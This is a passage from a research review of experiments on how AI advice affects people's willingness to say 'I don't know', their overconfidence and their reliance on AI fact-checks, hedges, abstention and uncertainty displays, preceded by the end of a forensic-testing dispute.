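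Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who has worked with Scurich, went much further, writing that the Houston data refute the whole enterprise of black-box studies as researchers have conducted them. The data cover too few examiners to support that conclusion. Guyll told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions from the data, but would not discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist whose testimony the 2025 paper quotes, said that the paper left out important context and that setting tests in one laboratory against national studies with their own protocols was "comparing apples to oranges".

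Michael Peat, the editor of the journal that published the paper, told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns. The journal does not seem to have announced an outcome. Scurich said the criticisms did not amount to much, but did not answer Undark's question about the investigation.

A better test would give the same mock cases to two randomly chosen groups of examiners and tell only one group that the cases were mock. Convincing mock cases are hard to make. Stout says his staff are still working out how to produce bullets that look as if they have passed through a person and hit a wall, because bullets fired into a laboratory tank look too clean.

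## What happens to "I don't know" when AI advice is available?

AI assistants offer an answer to almost any question. In 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who could get these answers almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. Everyone in the five experiments could say "I don't know", so the results show how AI advice changes the use of that option, but not how many errors the option prevents.

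### Six questions about films

The questions concerned small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model trained mostly on online text would probably make up the answers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. If its advice had been good, it would have been sensible for people to follow it instead of saying "I don't know".

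In Study 1a, 314 people answered the six questions. The researchers randomly gave some of them a button that sent the question to the model and showed its reply before they typed their own answer. The suspension rate was 36% without the AI and 6% with it. The model had failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b, with 310 new people, the researchers instead showed anyone who asked for advice one of three replies that the model had given earlier. The suspension rate was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

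### Paying for right answers

A wrong answer cost nothing in these two experiments. In the next three, the researchers randomly varied both the AI advice and the payment. Some people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The others received only a fixed fee.

In Study 2 (812 people), participants were told the payment rule once at the start and rated their confidence after every question. In Study 3 (843 people), they saw the payment rule on every question and did not rate their confidence. Study 4 (853 people) was the same as Study 3 except that the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table shows each result as a share of all questions.

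| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, fixed fee | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, fixed fee | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, fixed fee | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

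Marcoccia and colleagues describe the effect as one of "merely having access" to AI advice, but Studies 2 and 3 cannot separate the effect of being able to ask from the effect of reading an answer, because people who could ask usually did. Those on the fixed fee asked on 5.4 of the six questions in Study 2 and 5.3 in Study 3, and those paid for accuracy asked on 4.9 and 4.5. In Study 4, everyone in the AI groups saw an answer without having to ask, and the suspension rates were almost the same as in Study 3. Seeing an answer seems to be enough to produce the effect, which matters for search engines that put an AI summary above the results.

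The researchers had predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that the increase would be smaller when AI advice was available. It was not significantly smaller in any of the three studies. In Study 3, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by about 9 percentage points without AI advice and 6 with it. In Study 4, the increases were about 5 points without advice and 6 with it. In Study 2, payment made no significant difference in either group. The researchers conclude that AI advice and payment acted largely independently.

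That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. Payment in Study 3 multiplied the suspension rate by 1.3 without AI advice and by more than 4 with it, so the effect was proportionally larger for people who had the advice, the opposite of the prediction. Either way, people with AI advice said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

The payments were also a weak test of whether AI makes people ignore the cost of errors. With a gain of 10 cents for a right answer and a loss of 10 cents for a wrong one, anyone more than 50% confident earns more on average by answering than by saying "I don't know". Average confidence with AI advice in Study 2 was about 75%, and someone that sure should answer with or without the penalty. If the payments had instead been 10 cents for a right answer, 9 cents for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, the break-even confidence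 would have been 90%. A person who was 75% sure would then have earned more on average by saying "I don't know".

Participants would have done better on average by answering "I don't know" to every question, which would have lost them nothing. According to the averages in the table, those who were paid for accuracy lost about 3 to 7 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 to 39 cents with it.

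### Where the extra errors came from

In Study 4, AI advice led people on the fixed fee to give 33 fewer "I don't know" responses and 53 more wrong answers per 100 questions, with 20 of those wrong answers replacing right ones. So the advice also led people away from answers they would have got right by themselves, and they would have made more errors even if they had said "I don't know" as often as before.

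People on the fixed fee seem to have copied almost everything they saw. The researchers describe the 18 recorded replies as incorrect, but their scoring key accepts one of them, which gives the turtle's colour as green. A second might also count as correct, because it says the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wore white with blue trim and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every reply would have got between 6% and 11% of the questions right, depending on how the coders treated the second reply, and the actual figures were 7% to 11%.

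The answer key was lenient in other ways too, accepting "a car" for Monica's vehicle, "a cat" for a pet in another film, and green, brown or blue for the turtle. A person who had never seen the films could score well by guessing the obvious answer, so some of the right answers that the AI displaced were probably guesses. Some people who said "I don't know" without AI may also have been able to guess correctly, but the experiments can't show how many because nobody had to answer.

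In Study 4, payment partly offset the harm from AI advice. It reduced wrong answers with AI by 13 per 100 questions, of which about 7 became right answers and 6 became "I don't know". Without AI, payment made no difference to the share of right answers. (One sentence in the article reverses this, but the figures are clear.) Participants with AI could not avoid seeing the advice, so those who were paid must have rejected more of it, perhaps after looking for the answer elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

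Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. That may be right, but even people paid for accuracy got only a little more than half as many questions right with AI as without it.

### A lower threshold or higher confidence?

Among people paid a fixed fee in Study 2, those without AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right, while those with AI were 76% confident and got 10% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points without AI and 66 with it. For people paid for accuracy, the gap was 4 points without AI and 56 with it.

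The close match between confidence and accuracy without AI is a little uncertain, because people also rated their confidence after saying "I don't know", and it is hard to know what they meant by those ratings. If they all entered 0% in those cases, their average confidence in their actual answers was about 36%, and about 33% of those answers were right, so the match would still be close. With AI, people said "I don't know" too rarely for this to matter.

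Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, this would be a change in control. Someone who used to need 40% confidence before answering might now need only 20%. A change in monitoring would also lower the suspension rate. In that case, she would still need 40% confidence, but the AI's answer would raise her confidence from 30% to 75%.

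The next table uses invented figures to show that the two explanations can produce the same suspension rate. In this example, people are asked 100 questions and always answer when they are at least 30% confident.

| | Questions with confidence below 30% | Share of these marked "I don't know" | Total "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| With AI, higher confidence | 5 | 60% | 3 |
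| With AI, lower threshold | 50 | 6% | 3 |

A lower threshold for answering cannot be the whole explanation, because it would make people more willing to answer but no surer of their answers. Average confidence rose by 46 points in Study 2. Only 17% of responses were "I don't know", so even if confidence on those questions had gone from 0% to 100% with AI, the average would have risen by only 17 points. People must have become more confident on questions they would have answered anyway.

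Higher confidence alone could explain the fall in suspension, and other evidence makes this plausible. Ackerman found that people's confidence in the answers they withheld was stable across incentives, tasks and wordings, although none of her participants had AI advice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls this "confidence transfer" and treats it as one way AI separates people's sense of their competence from their performance. The threshold may also have fallen, but Marcoccia and colleagues' results can be explained without that.

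To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to collect a best answer and a confidence rating for every question before the person decides whether to submit or withhold the answer. The researcher could then compare people with and without AI at the same level of confidence. For example, the threshold has fallen if people who are 30% sure withhold their answers less often with AI, but only confidence has changed if they withhold them equally often. Control sensitivity would show other changes, such as people no longer consulting their confidence. *No Special K!* (2007), a study of penalties on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used a similar method, with best guesses for the questions that people had left blank.

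The ratings from Study 2 are not enough for this comparison. About 200 people had AI advice and the fixed fee, but together they gave only about 17 "I don't know" responses, none with a best guess attached. A new experiment would need advice that left people in doubt more often.

How to get people to admit doubt again depends on why they say "I don't know" less often when they have AI advice. A reminder that errors have serious consequences might help if they have become willing to answer with less confidence, but people who are too sure of what the AI told them need to find out how often it is wrong.

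### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the advice were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Suppose someone has found AI systems right about 75% of the time, and thinks her own guess about a turtle has a 30% chance of being right. She could reasonably give the AI's answer with 75% confidence. Her mistake would be to assume that the AI is as reliable on obscure film details as on other subjects.

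The researchers also find the deference striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a person with no idea what colour the turtle is has no opinion to defend. It applies better to people who would otherwise have answered correctly, and the fall in right answers shows there were many of them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly people could discover that an AI was unreliable, using questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. People first chose one of two answers to each of 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI system for up to five minutes each and answered those again. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every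 time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI persuaded people 48% of the time if it had always been wrong and 38% of the time if it had always been right. People relied heavily on the AI from the start and became less trusting only when they saw evidence of its errors.

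These experiments are closer to a true-or-false check than the film questions are, but participants had to choose one of two answers. The experiments therefore cannot show whether someone who doubts the AI would answer "uncertain" if that were an option. They do suggest that six film questions without feedback would have taught people little about the AI's accuracy.

Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, and people trusted the AI more often (83% of the time, compared with 65%). Marcoccia and colleagues did not make this comparison. Only their AI groups saw suggested answers, so suggestions from a stranger might also have reduced "I don't know" responses, though perhaps by less. Someone could test this by showing all participants the same 18 replies and telling only half the participants that an AI wrote them.

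### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also studied what people do with wrong AI answers, but their AI gave the right answer about half the time. They call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

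In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants worked alone and others could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If right and wrong answers were equally common, about 54% of the advice people followed would be right, so their judgement filtered out few of the errors.

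| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 46% | 71% | 32% |

Average confidence was 65% among people who worked alone and 77% among people with the AI, who got about 51% of the puzzles right overall. Both groups were overconfident, by about 20 points without AI and 26 with it. This increase is far smaller than the one in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, mainly because the AI's right answers raised accuracy along with confidence. The large gap on the film questions depends on advice that was almost always wrong.

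Shaw and Nave scored people's typed answers only as right or wrong, so they did not measure whether people withheld judgement. Few people might have used an "I don't know" button anyway, since Ackerman's participants rarely used one on misleading problems of the same type. AI advice can greatly reduce "I don't know" answers to questions like film trivia, which make people aware of their ignorance. It has few such answers to reduce on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, because people feel that they know the answer.

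In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92%, compared with 88%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

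The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it does not show which helped. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback mattered a good deal. Payment on the film questions had some effect without feedback, but those participants also lost money for wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's participants lost nothing for wrong answers, so they could not have earned more by saying "I don't know", even if they had been able to.

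Confidence was of limited use for spotting bad advice. In the same experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles where the AI was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Answers with 10 points more confidence did have 22% higher odds of being right. But if the AI's errors feel as convincing as its right answers, people who withhold the answers they doubt will still give many of its wrong answers. The readers who had picked up false claims from a story had the same problem.

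### Asking as a way of saying "I don't know"

An earlier experiment on Internet access seems to contradict the AI results. In *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, Risko and two colleagues asked people whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. In one condition, people who said they did not know moved on to the next question. In the other, they had to look the answer up online. People were less willing to say they knew the answer when they had Internet access.

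The results are compatible because "I don't know" had different consequences in the experiments. In Risko's experiment, participants got an answer by saying "I don't know", so someone who was 60% sure might as well say it and find out. In the film experiments, people could get the AI's answer before they responded, so they already had something to write.

People who asked the AI about five of the six films may have been admitting ignorance by asking. Someone who clicks the advice button because she has no idea what Monica drives has noticed her doubt and acted on it, but her final answer, "a Fiat 500", looks the same as if she had known. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to save effort, so asking for advice is weaker evidence of doubt than answering "I don't know".

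An editor could preserve some of this information by recording whether a checker consulted an AI before giving a verdict, or by asking for a first verdict before showing the AI's. The first method doesn't work when the AI's answer appears automatically, as in Study 4, because the checker doesn't have to request it.

### From film trivia to true-or-false checks

On an open question, people may say "I don't know" because no answer comes to mind, and the AI can suggest one. Someone checking whether a claim is true already knows both possible verdicts, so the AI can only push her towards one of them. AI advice may therefore reduce uncertain answers less in these tasks than it did on the film questions. Even without AI advice, people seem to use the "uncertain" option less in true-or-false tasks, as the students in the story experiments did.

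AI advice reduced the rate of "I don't know" answers by 16 to 19 percentage points in Study 2 and by 29 to 41 points in the other studies, even though the questions were the same. The rate with AI was close to zero in almost every case, so the size of the drop mostly reflects how often people said "I don't know" without it. The confidence ratings in Study 2 may have discouraged people from giving that answer.

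No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments yet, although Study 1b was a direct replication by the same researchers. No published experiment seems to randomly vary both the uncertain option and AI advice. Such an experiment would need four groups, one for each combination, and would show how many wrong verdicts the option prevents with and without AI advice.

The existing results set a rough limit on how much removing the option could matter under similar conditions. With AI advice and no payment for accuracy, people said "I don't know" to only 1% to 6% of the film questions. Removing the option would have forced at most that share of responses to change. The option therefore could not have prevented many errors, unless it also affects the answers people do give.

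The AI's accuracy would matter just as much. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people's willingness to suspend judgement may not fall as sharply when advice is usually correct. When they put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, the models were often right, though all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle. The recorded replies were also all definite, whereas in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI gives no recommendation on some tasks.

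Fewer "uncertain" answers can be an improvement if the AI is accurate enough on the claims that the checker would have left undecided. Suppose she would mark 25 of 100 claims "uncertain", but follows an AI's verdict on them instead. A right verdict earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and "uncertain" scores 0. If the AI is right on 80% of the 25 claims, she gets 20 right and 5 wrong, and her score rises by 5 points. If it is right on only 60%, she gets 15 right and 10 wrong, and her score falls by 15 points. The AI's accuracy on all 100 claims could be the same in both cases. Its accuracy on the 25 may be lower than its overall accuracy, because claims that are hard for the checker may well be hard for the AI too.

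## What happens when the AI says it is uncertain?

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's definite answers to film questions almost stopped saying "I don't know". But an AI can also express doubt, by answering "unsure", giving no answer, or giving an answer with a warning. A person who answers "uncertain" ends the check without a verdict, but when an AI does so, someone still has to decide what its doubt means and what to do about the claim.

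Suppose an AI replies that it cannot confirm whether Shakira is Canadian. One checker decides there is no good evidence for the claim and answers "false". Another notices that the AI found nothing against it and answers "true". A third searches for her citizenship.

People interpret an AI's expressions of uncertainty in different ways. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 186 people why a system had sometimes expressed uncertainty. More than half (102) thought it could not answer the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting sources. Ten thought the question was inherently difficult, and five thought the system wanted them to check. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid liability.

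Telling people that an AI is uncertain can reduce over-reliance just by making them follow all its advice less often. Suppose a checker follows 90% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the warning lowers these figures to 75% and 45%, she relies on the AI less but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it instead lowers them to 88% and 45%, her reliance has become more appropriate.

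None of the experiments below varied whether people could answer "uncertain" themselves. They varied what the AI said or showed.

### An unsure fact-checker

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. About half the participants were asked whether they believed each headline and the rest whether they would share it, and everyone had to answer "yes" or "no". Some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each one, could click to see it, or saw a fact-check written by a person.

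The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model that could not search the web, and ran the AI part of the experiment in March 2023. They classified the model's assessments as follows.

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| False headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines. Excluding "unsure" responses, its accuracy was 84%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data but reports an accuracy of 52% because it counts "unsure" as wrong.

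DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw every AI assessment than among those who saw none, but the difference was not significant. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

The human fact-checks mainly raised belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it gave people little help where they needed it most. The comparison does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than ChatGPT, because the human fact-checks were always right and also commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected the data on them a year later.

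ChatGPT's answers made people's judgements of some headlines worse. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them, and belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when it wrongly called them false. Its correct "false" verdicts did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines. People's reliance on the AI therefore did not become more appropriate.

The result for "unsure" comes from only two headlines, so it may not apply to others. ChatGPT's unsure replies often began with words such as "It is possible that", which people may have read as mild support. They may also have noticed that ChatGPT called more than half of the headlines false, and taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline was more likely to be true. That inference would have been sensible, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. But it should also have raised belief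 in those 13, and the researchers found no significant increase.

People who could choose whether to see the assessments opened them for about half the headlines. When they opened an assessment that correctly called a headline false, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than when they left the assessment unopened. The assessments probably did not cause this difference, because people may have opened them for headlines they already believed.

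A newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), had more encouraging results with a live chatbot, although wrong verdicts still influenced people's beliefs. The researchers suggest the chatbot may have helped because it was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, because people could ask it unlimited questions, or because all the headlines were recent. The study changed all of these at once, so it does not show which mattered.

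### Saying nothing

An unsure AI can withhold its answer, which is called AI abstention. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) tested this with 108 people who decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The researchers knew the right answers because they knew which product each writer was describing.

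A simulated AI gave everyone the right answer for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one randomly chosen group the right answer, another the wrong answer and a third no answer. People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with right suggestions, 69% with no suggestions and 42% with wrong ones. Compared with no suggestions, right ones raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, which was not a significant difference, and wrong ones lowered it by 27 points.

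Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because people were already right 69% of the time and so had more right answers to spoil than errors to correct. Right suggestions corrected about a quarter of the errors people would otherwise have made, while wrong ones spoiled about two-fifths of the answers they would have got right. Wrong suggestions therefore still seem to have had more influence, but the estimate of a quarter is too uncertain to confirm this.

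These results give a rough idea of when an AI should withhold its suggestions. If it is right on a share *a* of the ambiguous phrases, people who see its suggestions should label 76*a* + 42(1 − *a*) percent correctly. This exceeds the 69% they get right without suggestions only if *a* is above about 79%. An AI that is right on 70% of such phrases would make people less accurate, even though it is slightly more accurate than they are alone.

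The calculation assumes that people respond to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions as they did when the suggestions were all right or all wrong. Feedback could change how they respond, but without it they may not notice that some suggestions are wrong. In the group with wrong suggestions, 56% said the AI had not influenced them. The group also rated the AI about as competent and trustworthy as the other groups did, probably because it had been right on all the clear phrases.

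When the AI gave no advice on the ambiguous phrases, people could not over-rely on it, but the experiment did not test whether this made them better at judging the advice they did receive.

### Silence and later advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to an AI's advice if the AI is sometimes silent. They had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. People chose an option and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's message and kept or changed their choice, but never learned whether they had been right.

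The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise when its input was judged beneficial. For the second group, the AI showed the message "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions. The researchers measured the effect on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. The AI always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, and switching to that option counted as accepting the advice.

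The researchers chose at random which decisions came without AI advice. Real systems usually withhold advice for a reason, such as the difficulty of the question. But if the researchers had withheld it only on hard decisions, they could not have separated people's reaction to missing advice from their reaction to difficulty.

They also kept the quality of the advice constant by having the AI recommend only good options. Withholding an AI's worst advice should improve the average quality of the rest, which could by itself make people more willing to follow it. Because quality was constant here, any change in acceptance must have come from people's experience of an AI that sometimes gave no advice, or from what they had been told about it.

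Before making the decisions, people rated their own financial skills. The researchers call the 115 people who rated themselves highest "experts", although few may have had professional expertise.

| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points among self-rated experts and fell by 5 points among everyone else. The difference between the two effects was significant, but the fall among non-experts was not in the main analysis. The two changes almost cancel out across all participants, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that silence made no difference.

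People's belief in their own ability seems to have mattered more than the ability itself. When the researchers compared people by the accuracy of their first choices instead of by their self-ratings, they found no significant difference in how people responded to silence.

#### Did silence make advice less tiring?

Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts get tired of comparing each AI recommendation with their own judgement and deciding whether to trust it. If the AI occasionally gave no advice, these experts would get a rest and stay willing to consider its recommendations. People who feel less capable would get no such relief, because without advice they face a difficult decision alone.

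Some of the evidence fits this account. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence (57% when the AI always advised and 61% when it would later be silent). Afterwards the rates were 41% and 67% respectively. Silence therefore seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance, although this analysis used only 182 responses and the decline was not quite statistically significant. The similar rates before the first silence suggest that the instructions alone did not cause the difference.

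After the last decision, people rated from 1 to 5 how mentally demanding the advice had been. Among self-rated experts, the average was 2.6 if the AI always advised and 2.1 if it was sometimes silent. Among everyone else, it was 2.8 in both groups.

But the lower burden explains only a small part of the change in acceptance. In the researchers' statistical model, it raised acceptance among self-rated experts by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. The researchers still argue that burden accounts for the effect, because they found almost no direct effect of silence once they had allowed for burden. However, they assumed that any direct effect was the same for self-rated experts and everyone else. Since acceptance rose in one group and fell in the other, a single figure for both would be close to zero even if burden had nothing to do with either change.

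People also rated the burden after they had accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting it may have made them remember the process as easier, rather than a lower burden making them more likely to accept. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with the account but does not prove it.

Another possible explanation is that self-rated experts in the other group lost patience with unnecessary advice. In cases where the AI said nothing to one group, it recommended that the other group switch to the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that people the AI disagreed with more often accepted less advice later, but with so few self-rated experts they could easily have missed such an effect. A better comparison would include a third group whose AI confirmed good choices instead of recommending a switch.

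#### More acceptance, but of good advice only

In exploratory analyses, self-rated experts made better use of the AI's advice when it sometimes gave none. Their acceptance of advice rose more clearly when their first choice was poor than when it was good, though the rise for poor first choices narrowly missed statistical significance. Their final choices also improved relative to everyone else's.

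Appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, however, and the experiment tested only the first because the AI never gave bad advice. People who became more willing to switch might also have followed more wrong recommendations. Suppose the AI gives 100 recommendations, 25 of them wrong, and self-rated experts become 15 percentage points more likely to accept any of them. They would accept about 11 more right recommendations and 4 more wrong ones. They would rely on the AI more without getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

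An AI that is silent at random also misses chances to correct poor choices, which made up about a quarter of people's first choices on the first two decisions. People who had been told that the AI advised when its advice would help might even take its silence as approval. "No advice available" also differs from "I'm uncertain", which might have made people doubt the AI instead of giving them a break from its advice.

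### "I'm not sure, but..."

An AI's answer can also include a statement of doubt. Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw AI answers, which were correct for half the questions. In two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could search online.

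People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. People who saw general hedges got 68% right, which was not significantly higher than 64%. People without AI got 74% right, so even the better hedge only made up for the accuracy people lost by using a very unreliable AI.

The next table separates the questions that the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong.

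| Questions people answered correctly | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |
| AI with general hedges | 89% | 40% |

When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, agreement with its wrong answers fell from 67% to 52%, while agreement with its right answers barely changed. In this exploratory analysis, people therefore relied on the AI more appropriately when it hedged.

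The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges could not indicate which answers were wrong. People must have identified the wrong answers in some other way, probably by checking. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A hedge may therefore work best when people have time to look for better evidence.

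Hedging also lowers accuracy when the AI's answer is right. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when it was right. On these figures, the hedge helps only if the AI has less than about a 70% chance of being right. The general hedge raised accuracy by 15 points on wrong answers but lowered it by 12 on right ones, so the threshold was about 57%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that an AI should not hedge every answer it is slightly unsure of.

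First-person hedges also seem to have made people more cautious about answers without them. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system in future. This caution was useful with an AI that was wrong half the time, but it could lead people to reject good advice from a more accurate one.

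### Marking doubtful words and steps

A long answer may mix well-supported claims with doubtful ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts are doubtful. The researchers randomly assigned 192 people to see one of four versions of an AI's answers to eight medical questions. Half the AI's answers were right, and participants had to answer each question "yes" or "no".

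One version showed no uncertainty, and another showed a single score for the whole answer. A third showed a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth highlighted words in red, using darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability when it wrote the answer. People could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

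| Agreement with the AI | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 31 points |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Scores for the arguments | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 31 points |

Highlighting words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, a small but significant rise. Agreement rose by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people relied on the AI more without getting better at recognising its errors. The score for the whole answer seems to have made people worse at recognising errors, but the differences between the versions in the last column were not significant.

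Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that highlighting reassured people. If only a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look more reliable. But a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give a word a low probability because a synonym would have worked as well, and may give a high probability to every word of a false statement.

The diagram of arguments did not significantly change agreement with the AI, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when the AI showed no uncertainty. They also felt less confident in their own answers. The researchers think people may have studied the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence, which would mean they relied on the AI's account of its own doubts to check its answers.

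People with the diagram seem to have chosen more carefully what to check. They searched the web for about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, whereas people who saw no uncertainty did not search significantly more often when the AI was wrong. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. The questions may have been too difficult, since one participant who reported careful searching and high confidence got only half of them right.

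It is also unclear how much of this was due to the level of detail. The versions differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so people may have responded to the diagram or red highlighting itself. The scores were often too optimistic, even for wrong answers. More accurate scores might have given people more reason to disagree with the AI when it was wrong.

Word highlighting had a different effect in a 400-person experiment that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises. Participants solved logic problems and made estimates from pictures. Highlighting, a permanent warning, and advice that only implied an answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But none of the three generally made reliance more appropriate, and in some conditions people became more confident after following wrong advice or rejecting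 right advice.

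## What should happen to the items people mark "uncertain"?

An editor who receives an "uncertain" answer can drop the claim, ask another checker, look for more evidence, send the claim to an expert, or show the first checker an AI's advice. The choice should depend partly on why the checker was uncertain. If the checker lacked some piece of knowledge, another person may have it. If the evidence doesn't settle the claim, more checkers won't settle it either, and the editor could report that the evidence is inconclusive.

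The experiments closest to this problem used items that an AI was unsure of, and people may mark different items "uncertain". None of these experiments varied whether people could answer "uncertain".

### Dropping the item

Dropping uncertain claims takes no further work, but the remaining claims are easier to check, on average, than the original set. Suppose the editor wants to know how often a chatbot's sentences are accurate. Of 100 sentences, 80 are easy to check and 20 are hard. If 60 of the easy sentences and 10 of the hard ones are accurate, the chatbot's accuracy is 70%, but she will estimate 75% if she drops the hard ones.

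Dropping uncertain items can raise measured accuracy substantially. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure of. If they had dropped those 280, its measured accuracy would have risen to about 92% without any improvement in the AI.

Researchers often drop doubtful items before an experiment starts. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) took statements from FEVEROUS and removed the roughly 3% labelled "Not Enough Information", along with many whose answer changes over time. This simplifies scoring but leaves out the claims for which "the evidence does not settle it" would have been the right answer.

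### Asking another person

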